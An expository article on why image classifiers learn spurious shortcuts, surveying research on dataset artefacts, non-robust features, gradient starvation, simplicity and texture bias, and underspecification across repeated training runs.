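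Automatic labelling is one source of systematic mistakes. Zech and colleagues had no labels for the Mount Sinai images, so they labelled 405 radiologists' reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest from their wording. In a check on 122 reports, the program missed 7 of the 41 that indicated pneumonia and wrongly marked 7 of the other 81 as pneumonia. For hernias, which were rare, they searched for the word "hernia", so a report that ruled out a hernia would have counted as a case. The held-out labels came from the same procedure, so if any of its mistakes correlate with something visible in the X-rays, a network that learns them will score better on both the training data and the held-out test.

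### Patterns too rare for the test to notice

These artefacts all affect a sizeable part of a category. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few examples it takes to teach a network a false pattern. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST's handwritten digits and a similar collection of clothing pictures, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in the corner or faint noise, to a few training images from one category. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that category rose by more than 10 percentage points.

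One to three altered training images could be enough for a network to learn a false pattern. With the strongest noise pattern, three altered images produced a significant increase on all three collections, for both target categories tried. Patterns spread over the whole image were generally easier to learn than small ones. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images stayed between 87.6 and 89.3 percent across all the networks, however many training images carried a pattern.

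A network can assign a class a higher probability without changing its answer. Accuracy on test images with the pattern fell further only once about 10 to 100 training images contained it. The strongest noise also caused some mistakes in networks trained without it, so part of the drop in accuracy did not come from learning a false pattern.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with natural backgrounds, using photographs sorted by both object and setting. They removed every training picture with a certain setting, such as autumn, then put back a few that showed a single kind of object, such as aeroplanes. Ten such pictures, less than 0.02 percent of the training set, were enough in five of nine trials to make the network give that object's label significantly more often to other objects in the same setting.

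A held-out test exposes a coincidental pattern only if the pattern appears in the held-out examples often enough to affect the score noticeably. Suppose that three camel photographs out of 60,000 training photographs happen to include a red bucket, and no cow photograph does. The pattern is a coincidence, but a held-out set of 10,000 photographs would contain, on average, only 0.5 photographs with a red bucket. If a network recognises animals by body shape but also leans towards "camel" when it sees a red bucket, each photograph it misclassifies because of a bucket lowers its accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

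### Pixels that mean nothing to people

A pattern that predicts the label but that nobody can interpret is harder to fault than a hospital token, which everyone agrees is not a sign of pneumonia. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues looked for uninterpretable patterns by repeatedly blanking out the pixel in a picture whose removal least reduced a trained network's confidence, until only 5 percent of the pixels remained.

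One kind of network correctly classified 95.2 percent of full CIFAR-10 test pictures and 94.8 percent of the pictures reduced in this way. New networks trained and tested only on reduced pictures reached 95.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for a random 5 percent of the pixels. Four people who looked at 100 of the reduced pictures averaged 19.2 percent, while guessing would score 10 percent. On ImageNet, the pixels sufficient for a confident answer were often outside the object. For a pizza, they were on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

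Carter and colleagues conclude that the remaining pixels are valid statistical signals in the data. But a trained network selected those pixels using the whole image, in both the training and test sets, so the selection itself may carry information about the answer. The comparison with random pixels does not rule this out, because a random selection carries no such information.

Carter and colleagues' own results give some reason to take the difficulty seriously. A second network of the same design, trained separately on full pictures, got only 25.8 percent of the first network's reduced pictures right. Two other designs got 29.2 and 27.5 percent. Without further training, other networks did only a little better than people. This also suggests that different networks rely on different pixels for the same answer, and Carter and colleagues infer that the training data allow many different rules.

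### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks use real regularities that people do not. Its evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Many researchers had attributed these mistakes to quirks of a particular network or training sample.

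Ilyas and colleagues start from a definition. Let y be the label, written as +1 or −1, and let f(x) be a feature of the picture x, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that it correlates with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst small change δ to each picture:

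average of [ smallest value of y · f(x + δ) over the allowed changes δ ] > 0.

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.02 units brighter than normal in camel pictures and 0.02 units darker in cow pictures, and that each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel barely helps to tell the animals apart. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so checking whether it is above or below normal gives the right animal about 98 percent of the time. If an opponent darkens every pixel of a camel picture by 0.04 units, far less than the normal variation, the average indicates "cow" just as reliably.

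Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain useful features of this kind. They took each training picture, say of a dog, changed it very slightly until a trained network classified it as something else, say a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

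| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for the whole category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The third row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in training has the label "cat", a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned something else from the altered pictures that also identifies real cats. In the second row, a little of the visible information could have leaked into the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a measurement that found the effect to be small. Such leakage cannot explain the third row's result, because there the visible features point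 to the wrong answer.

These features are therefore real patterns that more than one network learns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because training a network only for accuracy does not favor features people find natural, such as a tail or an ear, over others that predict equally well.

The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues say so. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, propose a way to separate two kinds of adversarial example. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and check whether the altered picture also changes the copies' answers. If it does, the change has probably affected a feature of the data. Otherwise, the attack has exploited a flaw in that one network, which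 the researchers call a bug.

Crawford and colleagues applied flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95 percent of the time, while those built to fool only one network went back to their original label about 86 percent of the time. A sizeable share of the successful attacks were bugs when attacks were limited to very small changes, but most used features of the data when larger changes were allowed.

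Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment and again found that networks trained on pictures with apparently wrong labels did well on the normal test. They had less success with a companion experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to rebuild the training set so that only robust features would be useful. A network trained on the rebuilt set withstood attacks better than an ordinary network, but at one common attack strength it classified only 2.0 percent of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 61.6 percent for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues explain the gap by showing that such rebuilt sets still contain non-robust features.

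### Are these features false?

A non-robust feature passes the held-out test, so it is not a coincidence. Whether it is an artefact depends on where it comes from. The relabelling experiment cannot show this, because its test pictures came from the same source as its training pictures. The feature might come from the fur of cats, from the cameras, or from the software that shrank and compressed the pictures. The X-ray networks could identify a hospital from most parts of an image, and Zech and colleagues suspect that subtle differences in scanning, processing or compression made this possible. Like non-robust features, such traces would be predictive, spread over the picture and invisible to people.

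Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues for a third category besides signal and noise, which he calls artefacts. These patterns arise from the way a method processes its input, whereas the date stamp comes from how people collected the data. His example is a lens flare in a photograph, which is useful for predicting where the light source is, although the lens produced it and nothing of that shape was in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight regularly gave him a visual migraine while he was cycling. The jagged shapes in his vision predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but they were not part of it.

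Some of the networks' features may be like the flare, but others may be genuine patterns that humans can't see. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. A biologist who dismissed those contrasts because humans can't see them would misunderstand the birds' courtship. Buckner suggests that the patterns that help networks predict how proteins fold could also be genuine but invisible to us.

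Buckner connects the question to Goodman's riddle. The philosopher W. V. Quine had answered Goodman by arguing that we find "green" natural and "grue" odd because we evolved from ancestors who did well by noticing green things. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust the features we notice, but no reason to think others are useless. A network may start from different features and predict as well or better.

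He proposes three ways to tell the two apart. The first is to learn what causes each kind of feature. For example, image-generating networks used to produce faint checkerboards until researchers traced them to a particular setting and changed it. The second is triangulation, which means applying several methods to the same data and giving more credit to features they all find. The third is intervention. Treating the migraine changes nothing about the forest, so the jagged shapes were not a feature of the forest. But if changing a supposed pattern in a protein changed how it folds, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real.

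Triangulation, which compares the results of different methods, can expose artefacts that come from the network, but it is little use for those that come from the data. Four different ImageNet classifiers all labelled the same pictures of bird feeders as hummingbirds because they had all learned from the same photographs. Detecting their reliance on the feeder requires pictures from a different source rather than another method.

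Intervention is more promising if it changes how the pictures are made. One can photograph the same cats with other cameras and save the pictures in other formats. A feature that then disappears came from the camera or the file format. If it survives, and is missing from pictures of dogs taken in the same way, it probably belongs to the cats. Editing the pixels doesn't help make this distinction, because removing an invisible texture and removing the ears both change only the picture.

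Like Bell and Wang, Buckner thinks that whether a pattern counts as an artefact also depends on what the investigator wants. A film director who adds lens flares on purpose does not regard them as artefacts. The marks that reveal the hospital are a nuisance to someone diagnosing pneumonia, but they would be the true signal for an archivist trying to find out where an unlabelled X-ray was taken.

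## What decides which pattern a network learns?

Several patterns can pass the same held-out test, but a network trained on them will rely on some more than others. Even an arbitrary choice of measurement unit can decide which, as a model with only two weights shows.

### Two features and a unit of measurement

Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. In every training photograph, the measurement of body shape, x₁, equals y, and the measurement of the date stamp, x₂, equals 3y. The stamp predicts the label no better than body shape does, but whoever prepared the data recorded it in smaller units, so its numbers are three times larger. The model computes a score

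f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "cow" if the score is above zero. Logistic regression, the standard way to train such a model, uses the penalty

ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−y·f)).

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how fast the penalty falls as that weight grows. With step size η, this gives

change in w₁ = η · g · (y·x₁) = η · g

change in w₂ = η · g · (y·x₂) = 3 · η · g,

where g = 1/(1 + e^(y·f)) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer.

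The factor g is the same for both weights, so w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁ at every step. If both start at zero, w₂ = 3w₁ throughout training. The stamp's input values are also three times larger, so the stamp adds 3w₁ · 3y = 9w₁y to the score, while body shape adds w₁y.

A cow photographed by a camera that prints no stamp has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −3. Its score is w₁ − 9w₁ = −8w₁, so the model classifies it as a camel. The model follows the stamp whenever the two features disagree. If someone had recorded body shape in the smaller units, the same procedure would have produced a model that follows body shape. In general, a feature whose values are B times larger gets B² times the influence. In the earlier example with the 100 wrong labels, body shape and the stamp got equal weights only because both were measured as +1 or −1.

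Statisticians often rescale all features to the same spread before training, which would restore the tie. But a deep network builds its own features from pixels, and nobody sets their sizes, which depend on things like how much of the picture a pattern covers and the starting weights. Changing the training method does not necessarily help either. Adam, a popular method, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so here both weights would grow equally fast, and the stamp would still have three times the influence of body shape.

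This result depends on the model being able to fit every label. If the features sometimes disagree and no weighted sum of them fits all the labels, the training error is usually lowest at a single set of weights. Tripling a feature's values then only cuts its best weight to a third, and after enough training the model gives the same answers as it would have without the tripling.

### Gradient starvation

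The factor g also explains why a network may stop learning a useful feature. At the start, g is 1/2. When the model assigns the right answer a probability of 99 percent, g is 1/100, and every weight changes 50 times more slowly than at the start. If body shape were the only feature, the model would reach this probability at w₁ = ln 99, or about 4.6. With the stamp present, the score on a cow is 10w₁, so the model reaches it at w₁ ≈ 0.46. Body shape then has a tenth of the weight it would have had alone, although it predicts the label equally well in both cases.

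*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It describes a case where one feature appears in every example of a category and another appears in only some. Once the network has learned the common feature, little error remains from which to learn the rare one.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more general definition. Each feature has a strength s, which measures how readily changes to the weights alter the network's answers along that feature, and a response z, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

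dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0,

which means that making feature 1 stronger reduces the network's use of feature 2. They prove that this happens between two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, in a network simple enough to treat as a weighted sum of fixed features.

They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now learned an almost straight boundary that lay very close to the points and used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, standard regularisers and a different optimiser did not change this result.

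If overconfidence causes starvation, a penalty on large scores should reduce starvation by keeping g larger. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by training a network to separate coloured digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The digit's colour matched the label in the large majority of training images but in only a minority of test images. The researchers had corrupted 25 percent of the labels, so a network that ignored colour could score at most about 75 percent. The network scored 24 percent on the test with ordinary training and 68 percent with the penalty.

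The penalised network had still learned the colour. According to Pezeshki's web page on *Gradient Starvation*, both networks scored 9.4 percent when given only the colour, but the penalised one made less confident predictions, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour. The researchers tuned all the methods on the test set, as the page notes, so the result is good evidence for the mechanism but not for what a developer without such a test set would achieve.

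### Wide margins

Logistic regression never stops changing the weights, because g never reaches zero. If a weighted sum can separate the categories, the weights keep growing slowly, and their proportions approach those of the max-margin solution. The margin of an example is y·f, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side. The max-margin solution gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

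For the two features above, this means making w₁² + w₂² as small as possible while keeping w₁ + 3w₂ at least 1. The solution is w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, the same proportions as before. Using body shape alone would require a squared weight of 1, compared with 1/9 for the stamp alone.

A model can favor a large feature in this way even when only a smaller one predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples. One feature always equalled the label. A second feature, the shortcut, was ten times larger but matched the label only 90 percent of the time, and another 298 features were noise. The model classified every training example correctly. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, it scored below 40 percent on new examples in which the shortcut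 matched the label only 10 percent of the time. A model that used only the perfect feature would have scored 100 percent on both sets.

The model had memorised the exceptions. This can take less weight than using the perfect feature. For example, suppose the date stamp is ten times larger than body shape but wrong on 10 of 1,000 photographs, and each photograph has a private feature of size 17, about the combined size of 300 random measurements each typically of size 1. The max-margin solution then builds its margins as follows.

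| Contribution to the margin | 990 photographs with the usual stamp | 10 exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body shape | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Date stamp | 0.856 | −0.856 |
| Private feature | 0.020 | 1.732 |
| Total | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The squared weights add up to about 0.12, compared with 1 for using body shape alone. A new photograph has none of the old private features, so if its stamp is misleading, its margin is 0.124 − 0.856 = −0.732, and the model gets it wrong.

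In real data, the random details of different photographs overlap. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the model still relies more on the shortcut than on the true signal if the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few enough, and there are enough noise features. The model can have fewer weights than training examples, so the result does not require excess capacity.

They propose training methods that push all margins towards the same value instead of letting some grow without limit. They prove that if the true signal is perfect, the shortcut has exceptions, and there are more examples than features, only the true signal can give every example the same margin. These methods do not help when the stamp matches every label, because every pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 then gives equal margins, including a pair that ignores body shape.

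### The directions a network learns fastest

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that the pursuit of wide margins is the only cause. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a small training step on one photograph changes the network's score for another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the score for photograph x changes when each weight changes. In a very wide network, the kernel K stays almost constant during training. The network's error then splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of K (or eigenfunction, for continuous data). An eigenvector is a direction that K only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. With a squared-error penalty, the error along that direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt) over training time t.

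In a linear model, a feature three times larger than an unrelated one has an eigenvalue nine times larger. So by the time the error along the larger feature has fallen by 99 percent, the error along the smaller one has fallen by only 40 percent.

Lim and colleagues study data in clusters. Most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and a few belong to clusters in which it does not. For linear networks, they prove that the directions of the bigger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster centres are about equally far from zero, so the network learns them sooner. These directions also keep more influence once training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

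π·m / (v + π·m²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average spread within clusters.

With m = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster holding 90 percent of the data gets a weight of 0.64, and one holding 10 percent gets 0.17. If the clusters are very tight (v = 0.01), the weights rise to 0.99 and 0.91. The shortcut's lasting advantage therefore comes largely from scatter among the examples.

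These formulas assume squared error, which penalises scores that are too high as well as too low. The shortcut still dominates, even though this loss does not reward ever-wider margins. Lim and colleagues also prove that as the penalty Pezeshki and colleagues used on large scores becomes very strong, the weights approach the same proportions as under squared error.

The two accounts mostly concern different data. In Puli and colleagues' setting, one feature predicts the label perfectly, and minimizing squared error would recover it when there are more examples than features. In Lim and colleagues' setting, the clusters overlap a little, so no weighted sum of the features predicts the label perfectly, and relying partly on the shortcut reduces the error. Narrower margins may therefore prevent shortcuts in the first setting but not in the second.

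Lim and colleagues also measured a pretrained ResNet-18, a common network design, on photographs. They found that labels based on the shortcut aligned better than the true labels with the directions the network learns fastest. This evidence is weaker than the theorems because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

### Simple features against complex ones

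Some features also require the network to learn a more complicated rule than others do. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the categories. In its data, a simple feature was a number that was positive for one category and negative for the other. With a complex feature, the categories alternated in five or seven bands along the number line.

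Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which perfectly predicted the label by itself. They then shuffled features among the test examples to break their link with the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones, even when there were 249 of them. When the researchers removed the simple feature before training, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100 percent accuracy, so they had enough capacity and data to learn them.

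The result was the same with pictures. Each picture showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Shah and colleagues then changed the simple feature so that it could predict the label correctly at most 95 percent of the time, while every complex feature remained perfect. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature and scored 94 to 95 percent on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9 percent, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions, much as the logistic regression did. A developer who saw a held-out score of 95 percent would have no sign that the same data allowed a score of 100 percent.

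A preference for wide margins does not easily explain these findings. A network with the widest margin would combine the simple and complex features, because an example would then have to change in several ways at once before the answer changed. Shah and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent instead builds up the weights on the simple feature and leaves those on the complex one almost at their starting values, even if the complex feature offers the wider margin. So a preference for wide margins explains which features a weighted sum learns, but in networks with hidden layers a preference for simple features can override it.

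Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such experiments use partly artificial data because nobody has a general definition of a feature. They define features for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have a simplicity bias.

A network trained on ordinary photographs also favours simple features, but less strongly. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They counted a feature as complex if a simple readout could recover it only from the network's late layers. The simple features included watermarks and the colours of grass and sky, while the complex ones included ears, whiskers and insect legs. The simple features dominated early in training, and the complex ones emerged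 gradually and tended to matter less to the network's answers. But the network did learn whiskers, whereas Shah and colleagues' networks had ignored the complex features entirely. One likely reason is that no single simple feature is enough to classify the images in ImageNet.

### Availability against predictive power

A feature's complexity and size both affect how easily a network can extract it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease "availability" and distinguish it from "predictivity", the share of training labels that the feature gets right. They build on experiments by Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in which networks given two equally predictive image features mostly represented one of them, usually the one that a simple readout could best recover before training. In some cases, the networks relied on a less predictive feature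 because its relation to the label was simpler.

Hermann and colleagues generated 3,200 training examples from two hidden quantities. The intended one predicted the correct label 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut did so no more often. They converted both into 100 input numbers and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to those numbers. Even an ideal classifier may use a shortcut that carries some information, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did.

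When both features were right 90 percent of the time, networks relied on the larger one. When the shortcut was 64 times larger, they over-relied on it even though it was right only 85 percent of the time. Deeper networks were more biased, and purely linear models were relatively unbiased. This does not contradict the calculation with two weights, because the categories in this experiment overlap. No weighted sum can then fit every label, and rescaling a feature has little effect on a linear model that has finished training.

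Hermann and colleagues also derive how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a·μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance from each category's average to the midpoint, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has μ = 1.28, one that is right 85 percent has 1.04, and one that is right 60 percent has 0.25. The 85 percent feature should therefore outweigh the 90 percent one once it is about 1.24 times as large, and the 60 percent feature should do so once it is about five times as large. These thresholds are rough because the proof assumes little spread within each category and uses an approximate kernel.

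In images, a feature can be more available because it covers a larger area. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label. The network relied more on the circle when it was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the label more reliably.

The researchers found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a set of images showing water birds and land birds against water or land. The bird agreed with the label 99 percent of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would have. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. This is good evidence that availability matters, because these edits changed how prominent the background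 was without changing how well it predicted the label.

### Texture and shape

The availability account predicts that networks will favour texture, because it takes up more of a picture than outlines do. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape about 96 percent of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave it about 22 percent of the time.

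The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of different paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The same type of network, trained on the repainted pictures, classified images by shape rather than texture about 81 percent of the time. Its design therefore allowed it to use shape, but the original photographs had not required it to do so.

Area seems to be part of the reason. Hermann and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues in which the texture also filled the background of the picture. As the researchers faded the background, networks classified more and more by shape.

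Later models score much closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reports that its largest model chose shape 87 percent of the time, so a preference for texture is not a fixed property of neural networks. That model differs from the ResNet-50 in its design, its size and its far larger training set, and any or all of these could explain the higher score. A model that uses shape can still rely on other spurious patterns, such as the shape of a feeder in photos of hummingbirds.

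### How often the shortcut has to fail

A simple shortcut can lose its advantage if it is wrong often enough. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied this with parity functions. A parity function multiplies a set of inputs, each +1 or −1, so changing any one of them reverses the answer. The more inputs it includes, the harder it is for a network to learn. In a typical experiment, the true signal was the parity of ten inputs, and the shortcut was the parity of four others. The two agreed on 90 percent of the examples.

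Simpler shortcuts delayed the learning of the true signal for longer, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the true signal slowed it down. The shortcut made little difference up to a certain level of correlation, above which the training time rose suddenly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut has to be reliable enough to influence the weights more than the true signal does, and that a shortcut that is seldom wrong is harder to unlearn.

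Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the true signal perfectly, even when the coincidental pattern agreed with it on 99 percent of examples. Shah and colleagues' networks never did, although the simple feature in their data was right only 95 percent of the time. The tasks differ in several ways, but one important difference is probably that Qiu and colleagues supplied fresh examples throughout training, so their networks saw each exception only once and could not memorise it. On a fixed training set, memorising the exceptions removes the error that would otherwise lead the network to the true signal. When Qiu and colleagues limited the amount of data, networks that learned the true signal more slowly also performed worse.

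Some hidden units kept computing the shortcut even after others had learned to compute the true signal. When the correlation was strong, the weights connecting the shortcut units to the output also stayed fairly stable.

### Features unrelated to the label

Networks also learn features that do not predict the label at all. Tianren Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this feature contamination in a paper of that name, and attribute it to hidden units responding to only some examples.

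Suppose the brightness of a photograph is always positive and has the same average for cows and camels. In a single weighted sum, the cow photographs push the weight on brightness up, the camel photographs push it down, and the two effects cancel. But if a ReLU unit outputs zero for every camel, the camel photographs don't change its weights. Each cow photograph raises the unit's weights on both body shape and brightness, and no camel photograph lowers the brightness weight again, so the unit becomes a detector of bright cows.

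This causes little trouble while the photographs keep their usual brightness. If the team moves to a darker place, the unit responds less strongly to cows, and the network may make mistakes even though brightness was never correlated with the label. Removing every spurious pattern from the training set would not prevent this failure. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to copy the internal features of another network that coped well with a distribution shift, but the copies did not cope as well.

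Randomness can also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut, and the effect depends on where the randomness enters. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) added noise to coloured digits. The networks then relied more on colour, the shortcut, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Computing each training step from a smaller batch of examples, which makes the steps more random, reduced that reliance. Li and colleagues offer a theory in which small batches favour the true signal, but it assumes that the network already contains one part for the shortcut and another for the true signal.

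### When do these preferences favour the true signal?

A preference for simple or prominent features protects a network against many coincidental patterns. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that gradient starvation also helps when the training data and the data in use share a dominant feature, because the network then never learns the weaker features that might mislead it. People also tend to photograph things close up and in the centre of the frame, which makes the intended object easier for a network to detect.

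In most of the experiments above, the researchers deliberately made the shortcut the easy feature. The results show that networks learn easy features over difficult ones, but not how often spurious patterns are the easy ones in practice. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious patterns are the easy ones. Their hypothesis fits backgrounds, watermarks and date stamps, but not the labeller's mistake about brown cows lying down, where body shape is the simpler feature.

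Designers can change which functions a network favours by changing its components. According to Lai and Jin (2025) in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Teney and colleagues found that networks with random weights already favour functions of a particular complexity, and traced this to components such as ReLU units rather than to gradient descent. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues (2025) then searched for replacements for ReLU that suit particular tasks. For image classification, the best replacements were almost identical to the standard units. For tabular data, predicting continuous quantities, and some tasks with known shortcuts, units that favour more complex functions did better.

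The search still needs a way to score the candidates, and scoring them on photographs with the same stamps as the training set would not lead it to replace units that favour the stamp.

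## What happens when the same training is run again?

A learning method's preferences still leave some choices open. Suppose the cow and camel team trains its classifier ten times on the same 1,000 photographs, changing only the random seed. All ten classifiers score about the same on held-out photographs. The team then tests them on cows from a farm whose camera prints no date stamp. If some classifiers label the cows "cow" and others label them "camel", then chance determined whether each classifier relied on body shape or the stamp, since the photographs and the method were the same in every run.

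D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, ran this test on image, medical and language models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about the same on held-out data. This is a problem when the models behave differently on other data, because the procedure does not distinguish the model its designers want from the others.

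"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecification from structural failure, in which the artefact is the best predictor in the training data. The labeller's mistake about brown cows is a structural failure, because the rule that reproduces the mistake predicts the labels on the held-out photographs better than body shape does. The same happened with a real skin cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious marks. The doctors may have known things that the picture does not show, in which case the most accurate model has to use the ink.

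A structural failure should appear in every well-trained run, whereas the faults of an underspecified procedure can differ from run to run. Differences between runs therefore reveal underspecification. Agreement does not rule it out, because the training method may favor the same faulty pattern every time. The earlier model with two weights, for example, always followed the stamp because the stamp's numbers were larger.

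### An epidemic with two unknowns

The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of an epidemic. Let S be the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infected, R the number recovered and N the whole population. Then

dS/dt = −β · S · I/N

dI/dt = β · S · I/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S is close to N and the second equation becomes

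dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I.

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately.

The peak depends on the product β·D, the number of people one case infects at the start. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln(β·D))/(β·D). Three epidemics that all start growing at 0.1 per day can therefore end very differently.

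| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth rate | Share infected at the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 30% |

In a city of a million people, the first epidemic peaks at about 4,300 simultaneous infections and the third at about 300,000.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from these same equations, so the model was exactly right and only its two numbers, β and D, were unknown. They fitted both to the early counts by gradient descent. Fits that matched the counts equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Each step of gradient descent changes D by only 1/D² as much as β. If D starts at 20, it changes 1/400 as much as β, so the fit is reached almost entirely by changing β, and D ends close to where it began.

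More precise counts from the same early weeks would barely help, but later counts would help because S has fallen by then and the two numbers have separate effects. Epidemiologists also use outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

### Fifty runs on ImageNet

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. These copies shared that first stage and differed only in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. One stress test used the ordinary ImageNet test pictures, heavily pixelated, blurred or otherwise damaged. Another, ObjectNet, used new photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation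 between runs in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

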